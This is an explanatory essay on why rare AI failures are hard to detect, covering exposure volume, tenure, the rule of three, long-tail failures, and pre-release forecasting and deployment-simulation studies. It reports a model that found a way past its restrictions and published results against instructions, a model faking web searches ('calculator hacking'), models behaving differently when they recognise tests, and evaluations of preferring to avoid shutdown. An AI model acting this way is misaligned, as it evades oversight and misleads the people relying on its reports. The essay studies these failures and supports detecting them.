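# Exposure volume and calendar time in detecting rare AI failures

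## What does it mean for an AI failure to be rare?

Developers test an AI system before they release it, and afterwards they keep learning about its faults from users. Some faults are so rare that a test of ordinary size will not reveal them. How soon these faults are found after release depends partly on how many people use the system and partly on how long each person has been using it, and more of one does not always make up for less of the other.

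Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in one of every billion exchanges, regardless of who is asking or what came before. Suppose also that one user in 10,000 becomes dependent on the chatbot, unable to get through a day without it, after six months of regular use. If the service handles 3 billion exchanges a day, the harmful reply occurs about three times a day, or about 550 times in half a year. If 5.5 million users join in the first week and all of them stay, 550 become dependent. The totals match, but the developer could have about thirty harmful replies to study by day ten, while there would still be no dependent users on day 100.

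The harmful reply is rare per message, while dependence is rare per person who has stayed six months. Someone who writes four messages a day sends about 730 in half a year, so their chance of getting the harmful reply is roughly one in 1.4 million. The same person is nearly 140 times as likely to become dependent. Expressing dependence as one case per 7.3 million messages would be misleading, because that average spreads the risk over all messages, including those of the first week, which carry no immediate risk.

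### The scale of use

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, is the obvious example because OpenAI regularly publishes user figures. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users in August 2026. At its developer conference on 29 September, the company announced 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news-agency report that quotes the announcement. The company still gave the figure as 1.2 billion when it extended its Dots agent to more subscribers late in the year, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

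The number of daily messages is less certain. The latest company figure in circulation seems to be from the summer of 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek report that relays CNBC, gives it as more than 3 billion messages a day, or a little over four per weekly user. If that ratio still held at 1.2 billion users, the daily total would be around 5 billion. Three billion is safer to calculate with than this extrapolation, because newcomers may well write less than people who have used the product for months.

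Other published counts use units that can't be converted into messages without more information. OpenAI stated earlier in 2026 that its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, processes more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of words) per minute. The number of exchanges this represents depends on their length.

Some failures can happen only to certain users or in certain kinds of messages. According to OpenAI's August post, 7.8% of messages on individual accounts involve images and other media, so a fault confined to those messages has no chance to occur in the rest. ChatGPT's voice features have 250 million weekly users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, and a fault in spoken conversation can affect only those users.

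The user total also doesn't show how recently many people arrived. The Free Press Journal reports that Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, said ChatGPT had gained roughly 100 million users in each of two successive 30-day periods. At that pace, the 5.5 million people in the invented example would arrive in less than two days. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists figures from OpenAI's past announcements: 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024 and over 900 million in February 2026. So at most a quarter of the 1.2 billion were weekly users in December 2024, and at most one in twelve in November 2023. The true shares are lower, since some of the early users must have left.

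### Terms

The definitions below keep apart quantities that everyday talk about "usage" runs together. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | One message from a user and the system's reply to it | A question about a train time, with its answer |
| Exposure volume | The total number of interactions, or of users, under observation in a period | 3 billion interactions in a day |
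| Calendar time | Days elapsed since the system's release | Day 30 is the same day for an early user and for someone who joined yesterday |
| Tenure | How long one user has been using the system | Someone who joined on 1 March has a tenure of three months on 1 June |
| Dose | How much one user has used the system in total, in hours or messages | 20 messages a day for 90 days make 1,800 messages |
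| Hazard | The rate at which a failure strikes those who have not yet had it, at a given length of exposure | Of 10,000 unaffected users who enter month seven, two become dependent during that month |
| Person-time | The sum of the periods of observation of all the people in a study | Twelve people for a month each, or one person for a year, make one person-year |
| Delay | The minimum exposure before a failure can occur at all | With a delay of 30 days, a million new users followed for 29 days yield no case |
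| Background rate | How often the same outcome occurs in people who do not use the system | If one non-user in 100 develops insomnia in half a year, about 100 of 10,000 users would have done so anyway |

Hazard needs a more exact statement. Take the people whom the failure has not yet struck at exposure *t*, and follow them for a short further stretch Δ*t*. Then

h(t) ≈ (new cases between t and t + Δt) / (people still unaffected at t × Δt).

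The share of people who have had the failure by exposure *t* is 1 − exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from zero to *t*. For rare failures, this share is nearly equal to H(t). Two failures can therefore affect the same share of users within six months even if one has a low, constant hazard from the first day and the other has a hazard of zero for most of the period and a steep rise at the end.

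The harmful reply is a per-interaction failure, meaning its probability is roughly the same small number in every interaction, whatever came before. The dependence is a duration-dependent failure, one whose probability changes with how long something has already lasted. Person-time does not capture this difference. Twelve people followed for a month each and one person followed for a year both contribute a person-year, but only the person followed for a year could show an effect that takes six months to appear. Adding up person-time this way is harmless only if the hazard is constant.

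Tenure and dose usually grow together, though not at the same speed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the daily rate rose evenly over those months, the total dose would be about a quarter higher than the starting rate implied. OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026 and followed their activity to 31 May. Only accounts from the first six or seven weeks of that window could have reached six months by then, so the six-month result is based on much less data than the size of ChatGPT would suggest. The sample also excludes minors and banned users, which may be reasonable for a study of adoption, but a study of harm should include them.

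### Four clocks

A failure can depend on any of four clocks, and a large user base speeds up the one that counts interactions. If traffic doubles, the first one-in-a-billion reply arrives in half the time on average, even if no one uses the product more than before.

The time that passes within one conversation or agent run is distinct from both exposure volume and calendar time. (An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, often without a person approving each one.) OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or weeks, and sequences in which each step looks acceptable but the outcome is one that nobody would have approved. More users produce more of these runs but don't make any run longer. A developer who wants to observe the tenth hour of a run can start one in the morning and reach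 that hour the same day.

A user's tenure (how long they have used the AI) or dose (how much they have used it) accumulates across conversations, and a company can do little to speed this up. Heavy users build up dose quickly, but if a harm develops only after many nights of poor sleep, or months of seeing friends less and less, it will still take that long to appear in even the heaviest users.

It also matters which system the tenure refers to. RTTNews reports that in September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, an agent that carries out tasks on its own virtual computer and draws on a user's earlier conversations, and later extended it to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan. Someone who had subscribed to Plus for three years was still new to Dots when it reached that plan.

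Failures can also depend on the calendar date. If a tax threshold changes on 1 January and a model keeps giving the old one, the answer becomes wrong overnight for every user, including new ones. Heavy traffic on 31 December would not have revealed the problem, because it did not yet exist. A faulty update also makes answers wrong for every user at once.

The clocks run at the same time, so a complaint in the seventh month after release could be tied to any of them. One check is to compare people who joined last week with people who joined at launch, on the same date and in conversations of similar length. If the newcomers have the problem as often as the others, tenure is an unlikely cause. If only the long-standing users have it, tenure or dose is a more likely cause, although early adopters may also differ from later ones in age, occupation or other ways.

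### Occurrence, recognition and attribution

People may recognise a failure some time after it occurs, and trace it to the system later still. Detection, as used here, requires both recognition and attribution. With the harmful reply, all three events can happen within a minute if the user sees that the answer is dangerous and reports it, or weeks apart if the user takes it for good advice.

With dependence, the onset, the first time anyone notices, and the link to a chatbot would typically be spread out over time. Someone might become dependent in June and a sister might notice in September, but nobody connects it with a chatbot until a clinician has seen several such patients. Even then, the connection is only a suspicion until someone shows that the problem is more frequent among users than the background rate, and one person's chat log isn't enough to do that.

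Quick detection does not always undo the consequences either. In one incident OpenAI describes, a model on a long task spent about an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then posted its results on a public site, against its instructions. The company quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cite it.

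### The claim about wide deployment

Whether these distinctions matter in practice depends on an influential claim among AI developers that wide deployment reveals problems early enough to fix them. OpenAI calls its version of this idea iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps, learning from their use and applying the lessons to the next system. OpenAI's fullest statement of the idea, an early 2025 post titled *How we think about safety and alignment*, contrasts two views of progress. On the first, very powerful AI arrives in a sudden jump, so developers should treat present systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model. On the second, progress is continuous, so each system is practice for its successor and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had also argued, in an earlier statement on its approach to safety,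 that society must have time to adjust to increasingly capable AI.

The best reason to believe the claim is that tests before release do miss things. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that staff using its long-running model internally, under monitoring, had seen unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

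This is good evidence for a narrower claim. The deployment was small and internal, the company could inspect what the model did, and the failures unfolded within single runs. A public release to hundreds of millions of people shares few of those conditions. OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention since it restored access "several weeks ago". That is reassuring about failures that take hours to develop, but it is weak evidence against any that might take months.

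Soon after the 2025 post appeared, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that it subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is general, but it applies most strongly to slow harms, because a harm with a delay of six months can give no evidence of immediate danger. Suppose that the invented dependence had entered ChatGPT in February 2026, through a change that reached everyone at once. The first case could not have occurred until August, however many people used ChatGPT, and by then more than 900 million would have been exposed. If they all kept using it, about 90,000 of them would become dependent, and a fix in the week of the first case might come too late for many.

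Using lessons from one system to make the next one safe also depends on learning them before the next system is released. OpenAI cautions that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and a lesson that takes half a year to learn may well concern a model the company has already replaced.

Defenders of iterative deployment can fairly reply that withholding a product altogether would leave slow harm undiscovered, because the harm appears only after prolonged use. The 2025 post also allows for release to trusted users or into constrained settings when risks are high, and a small group given early access would begin the six months of use without exposing everybody else. If the harm affected one user in 10,000, a group of 30,000 would contain three cases on average. Finding none would make a rate that high unlikely, by the rule of three, a standard shortcut for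 interpreting a count of zero. This works only if the group resembles the later users and someone recognises the cases. The developer would also have to delay general release for half a year, along with the benefits that are OpenAI's other reason for deploying.

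## How quickly does heavy use reveal a failure that any single interaction can trigger?

The rule of three, which the early-access example relied on, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a failure has the same probability p in every interaction, and no interaction affects another. One interaction passes without the failure with probability 1 − p, so n interactions all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To get the rule, find the p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

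(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. At any higher p, the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance, and statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit. (For a 99% limit, 4.6 takes the place of 3.)

A developer who tries 10,000 prompts and sees no failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 3 in 10,000. That is weak assurance for a service with a billion interactions a day, because a failure at that rate would occur 300,000 times daily.

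The true value of p may be far below the upper limit, so the limit is not an estimate of p. Drug regulators face this problem when doctors report a side effect that nobody saw in the trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug-safety evidence, official guidance favours using the rule of three to assign such an effect a frequency, which can make it look more common than it is. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the effect, the limit is one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million.

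The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any trial with zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the investigators studied and for how long. For a chatbot, n should include only interactions in which a failure would have been noticed, which may be a small part of the traffic.

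### From trials to days

Read in the other direction, the rule gives the number of interactions needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure, which is 3/p. (After 1/p interactions the chance is only about 63%.) Dividing by the daily traffic turns this into a waiting time:

days = 3 / (p × interactions per day).

| Probability per interaction | Interactions needed | Wait at 1 billion a day | Wait at 3 billion a day |
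|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 3 million | 4 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 3 days | 1 day |
| One in a trillion | 3 trillion | 8 years | 2.7 years |

A billion prompts a day is a cautious assumption for the largest service. ChatGPT had reached that level by December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*, which gives a later daily total of more than 2.5 billion, including about 330 million from the United States. If only American prompts can trigger a failure, one that occurs in one of every billion of them would take nine days to reveal rather than three.

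The last row of the table is mostly theoretical. Eight years is about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, and the calculation assumes that the same model answers throughout. If a developer replaces the model after six months, it will have handled about 180 billion interactions at a billion a day. If no failure occurs in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 60 billion. A one-in-a-trillion failure has roughly a one-in-six chance of occurring at least once over the same period.

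### When messages are not separate trials

A billion messages count as a billion trials only if each gives the failure an independent chance to occur. Suppose that 100 million people send ten messages each, and that the failure depends only on a trait of the user, such as an unusual combination of account settings. Users with those settings get the failure every time. Each user's second to tenth messages add no information, so the effective sample is 100 million. If no failures are observed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100 million, ten times the 3 in a billion that a billion independent trials would give.

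The average number of failures can be the same whether failures strike messages independently or depend on the user, but the chance of seeing any failure can differ greatly. Suppose the rate is one in 300 million messages. If the messages are independent, a billion of them contain 3.3 failures on average and have a 96% chance of containing at least one. If the failure depends on the user, and each affected user has ten failures in a row, the average is still 3.3, but the chance of at least one failure is only 28%, so a developer who has seen none could easily have been lucky.

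Most failures probably lie between these extremes. A common correction from survey statistics is to divide the number of messages by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per user and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of one user's messages are. For a rare failure, ρ is close to the chance that a user's second message triggers it given that the first one did. With ten messages per user and a ρ of 0.1, a billion messages are equivalent to about 530 million independent ones.

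Growth in traffic therefore helps less with detection when it comes from the same people. OpenAI found a rise in daily messages among longer-standing users. That rise shortens the wait for a failure that occurs at random across messages, but not for one that depends on who is writing.

Failures that affect different users can also share a cause. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, object to treating failures in a fleet of self-driving cars as independent, because every car runs the same software and many cars meet the same event at once. Their examples include the switch to daylight saving time, a blizzard, pedestrians in Halloween costumes and a coordinated attack on a security flaw. Events like these can remove the time a developer may be counting on to fix a defect after it first appears and before it does much damage.

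The same could happen to a chatbot. A failure might average one in a billion interactions over the year but occur only on the day the clocks change. If the chatbot had a billion interactions a day and the clocks changed once a year, the developer might see no failures for months and then 365 in a single day. The table's three-day wait and the expectation of one failure a day would both be wrong.

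### Failures that the traffic cannot trigger

The failure probability p is the product q × r, where q is the share of interactions that contain the triggering situation and r is the chance of failure in that situation. A clean record limits only this product, so after a billion clean interactions, failure could still be certain in the triggering situation (r = 1) as long as q is below 3 in a billion. If nobody has yet supplied the situation, q and p are both zero in the observed traffic, and no volume of such traffic will reveal the failure.

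*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) draws this boundary for fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. The paper's statistical claims cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate. Ordinary users are a richer source of inputs than any fuzzer, but they too can only use the product they have. A chatbot without access to e-mail will never send a private message to the wrong person, even over billions of conversations. Once its developer connects it to users' mailboxes, q jumps from zero to a substantial value, and the earlier clean record is no evidence about r.

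Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for using results from one environment to predict reliability in another. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield treat a new mode of use almost as a new program, whose accumulated usage time starts again from zero. Their model predicts a burst of failures each time users start using the software in a new way.

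### The long tail

So far, p has been the probability of one particular failure. A system may have many possible failures, each negligible by itself, whose probabilities add up to a serious risk. Engineers call this a long tail or heavy tail. Koopman compares it to a lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably include no grand prize winner, even though the grand prize matters most to the players.

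A hypothetical example shows why fixing such failures one by one can be futile. Suppose one interaction in a million goes wrong, and there are a million different kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in a trillion per interaction. At a billion interactions a day, about 1,000 failures occur daily, and at first nearly every one is new. If the developer fixed each failure the day it occurred, the first 1,000 fixes would reduce the next day's total by only one. After a year and some 306,000 fixes, users would still encounter about 690 failures a day. Koopman, Kane and Black argue more generally that, for cars, removing even a large number of rarely triggered defects makes no material difference if the pool of such defects is practically infinite.

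The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* attributes the many kinds of failure to combinations of subsystems. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause trouble, the essay counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a problem could arise. That figure is too high because it counts the same six subsystems in every possible order and allows repeats. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, which is still far more than anyone could fix individually.

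One of the replies to the essay objects, more convincingly, that having many possible failures doesn't make them likely. As an example of a real failure, the commenter describes a car's software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. That is a single misclassification, and a fix for it might also cover people holding scooters or pushing prams.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind

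Developers can partly measure how heavy the tail is. The Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet recorded, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / n.

If one interaction is removed from the record, a failure it showed is new compared with the rest only if that kind of failure occurred exactly once. The share of interactions with such a failure therefore indicates how often the next interaction will reveal a new kind.

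Suppose reviewers read a million interactions and find 60 failures: one kind 40 times, another 12 times, a third three times and five kinds once each. The estimated chance that the next interaction reveals a new kind of failure is 5 in a million. The overall failure rate is 60 in a million, so about one failure in 12 should be of a new kind. Fixing the two most common kinds would remove 52 of the 60 failures. If the 60 failures had all been of different kinds, the estimate would be 60 in a million. Almost every further failure would then be of a new kind, and fixing individual kinds would achieve very little.

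Böhme applied the estimate to a fuzzer testing a widely used image library. Here the "kinds" were paths through the program's code, which could be harmless. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, after 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained, and the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. About twice as many inputs had made a new path about nine times less likely. The fuzzer had found no crash. A crash of an unknown type would have to come from a new path, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

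Kinds of failure are harder to define for a chatbot. The fuzzer labels each path automatically, but a person or a classifier has to decide whether a wrong dose of ibuprofen and a wrong dose of paracetamol are the same failure. Finer distinctions produce more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the formula gives zero. That is not a credible probability, so the rule of three is the safer guide in that case. The estimate also gives only the combined probability of the unseen kinds, not their number, which could be five or five million.

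### Common failures go first

The main reply to the long-tail argument is that the hypothetical million kinds of failure, all equally rare, are close to the worst possible case. Real failures differ in frequency, and the frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A single computer would hardly ever encounter one of these faults, but 10,000 computers running continuously would accumulate 5,000 years of running in six months.

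Bishop and Bloomfield use this to bound the remaining failure rate. A fault that occurs λ times a day has probability e^(−λt) of remaining undiscovered after t days, so its expected contribution to the remaining failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is small for frequent faults, because they have probably been discovered by then, and for rare faults, because they seldom occur. The contribution peaks at 1/(et), when λ = 1/t. A system that began with N faults will therefore have at most N/(et) failures a day on average. With 1,000 faults, that is about 3.7 a day after 100 days, whatever their original rates.

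For the system with a million kinds of failure, the bound after 1,000 days is 368 failures a day, which is also the rate it would actually have. If the faults are instead spread evenly across orders of magnitude of frequency, from common to extremely rare, the failure rate falls much faster. A system with ten failures a day after the first day of fixing would have one a day by day 10 and one every ten days by day 100. Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as much use, so with high traffic the first few come quickly and the later ones slowly.

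Actual testing can produce smaller gains than that. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. That 3.6-fold increase took nearly 12 times as much total running time.

This assumes that the fixes work. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound doubles if a fault has to cause two failures before anyone corrects it. With machine learning, there may be no single line of code to correct. Koopman warns that retraining may leave a fault in place, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses.

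A fix can also introduce a new fault. Bishop and Bloomfield expect this to matter little in the long run, while Koopman, Kane and Black would restart the count after every fix if field testing is the only evidence. The stricter rule seems right for a model that its developer retrains often. It is practical for moderately rare failures if the service is busy, because one day with a billion independent interactions and no failures brings the limit back to 3 in a billion.

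Failure counts also don't measure severity. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer that prevents 95% of fires but still goes bankrupt because the losses it cannot prevent are rare and enormous. Commenters replied that an insurer's losses are limited to the buildings it covers, and the author largely conceded the point. But severity can outweigh frequency even when every loss is limited. In the example with 60 failures, fixing the two most common kinds removes 87% of them. If those were misquoted train times and one of the five failures seen only once was a lethal drug dose, most of the harm would remain.

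## Can such failures be found before release instead?

A per-interaction failure can occur in anyone's first message, so a developer doesn't need users or months of waiting to find it. With enough computers, a developer could send an unreleased model 3 billion messages and have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion failure. But generating the replies would take about as much computing as running the largest service for a day, and the developer would then have to get them all checked. If another model checks them and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real failure.

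Developers therefore often search for failures instead of sampling at random. In red-teaming, people or other models write the prompts they think are most likely to cause a failure. A successful prompt proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary use would trigger it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, February 2025) notes that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. The paper's own method uses a test of a few hundred queries to forecast how a model will behave over many thousands.

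### Forecasting from the worst queries

The usual test sends each query to the model once and records whether the reply is harmful. A query that produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts will usually look the same in this test as one that never does. Jones and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show a given behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to successive words. For a broader behaviour, they have the model answer the same query many times and count the replies that show it.

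Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000). The risk from a release that will handle 100,000 queries depends on Q(100,000), and the test has too few queries to estimate that directly, so the researchers extrapolate.

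They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They then turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard curves. If the curve is the one known as the Gumbel distribution, high scores thin out in a simple way:

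ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is a straight line, and the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that, of 1,000 test queries, the tenth worst has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6) and the worst has one in 10,000 (10^−4). For simplicity, this example fits the line to these two points alone. Moving from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies the same proportional cut for every further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful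 reply.

The researchers justify the Gumbel curve in particular by analogy with how language models' errors shrink during training. They offer this as intuition, so the method's credibility depends on how it performs in tests.

### How good the forecasts were

The main test concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their two base models. Their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores in a sample, missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250.

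Most forecasts were off by less than a factor of 50. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the average miss in forecasts for 10,000 queries fell from a factor of about 140 to about 19. The method also erred in a fairly safe direction, underestimating the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

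These figures are for the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted any reply that contained a key term. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

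In a further test without hostile queries, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and asked the model multiple-choice questions with one bad option, such as avoiding being shut down. When no prompt in the small sample had made the bad option the likelier choice, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement over the bell curve's 0.18.

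The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful reply from up to 500,000 queries, each answered once. This chance could be high even if no single query was likely to produce a harmful reply, because many tiny probabilities add up. On average, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20.

The largest gap between test and forecast was about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. Jones and colleagues expect this to require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but that seems optimistic. If one query in ten million has an unusual form that always works, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include it, and the ten highest scores will not reflect it. The researchers tested only larger numbers of the same kind of query.

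### Replaying real conversations

Since then, some researchers have tried to measure rarer events with fewer samples, while OpenAI has replaced invented queries with real conversations, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the developer compares after release with the share the same grader finds in real traffic.

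In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, and compared forecasts with outcomes for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. With that error, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically have been forecast as 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

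The simulation predicted the direction of change well when the change was large. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's existing test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right in 7. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16.

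If OpenAI had simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, its forecast would have been about as accurate overall as the simulation's. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the average score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. The rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of those. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

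The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real product. Without those differences, they estimate, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 times. That figure is encouraging, but it is an estimate for a more realistic simulation than the one they ran.

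Calculator hacking is also the method's greatest success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated search through the simulated replies would have revealed it before release, even though nobody was looking for it. It was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the period. After the release of GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour, but they calculated that the search could have missed any that occurred less than about once in 35,000 replies.

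OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered. The team registered a set on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, which makes the comparison reasonably fair, but the final forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release that model.

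Models seldom recognise the simulation as a test, which gives it an advantage over ordinary tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore be less likely to do so in the simulation.

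Agents are harder to replay because they read and change things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to prevent. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff, another model simulated the tools' responses, using the original run, the code as it stood at the time and records of past responses. When a model then had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model didn't have those aids.

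### Public conversations and the lower limit

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of these chats, its predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT data. With WildChat, OpenAI also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

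*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, although they predate the model by more than a year. But in the six categories most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and such short chats contain little of the work people now give to agents.

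Even tests that use private data can miss many rare failures. OpenAI reports that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 3 billion messages a day, users would encounter a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages 15,000 times daily. More replays would lower the limit only in proportion to their number. A simulation of a million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a supplement to red-teaming and targeted tests of rare, severe risks.

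### Making rare events common

Importance sampling avoids the need for huge samples by making a failure common and then correcting the estimate. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 replies and an altered version fails once in ten. A thousand replies from the altered version contain about 100 failures. If each of those replies is 10,000 times likelier under the altered version, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, which brings the estimate back to one in 100,000. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, create the altered version by reversing and then exaggerating the change that safety training made to a model's word probabilities. Their main method uses the failures in a batch of 1,024 graded replies to calculate how the failure rate changes with the amount of exaggeration, then extends that trend back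 to the real model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to about one in 100,000. Reweighting the same replies, as in the example, was similarly accurate in typical cases but was sometimes wrong by orders of magnitude, because the altered model rarely wrote the programs in which the real one failed. The evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

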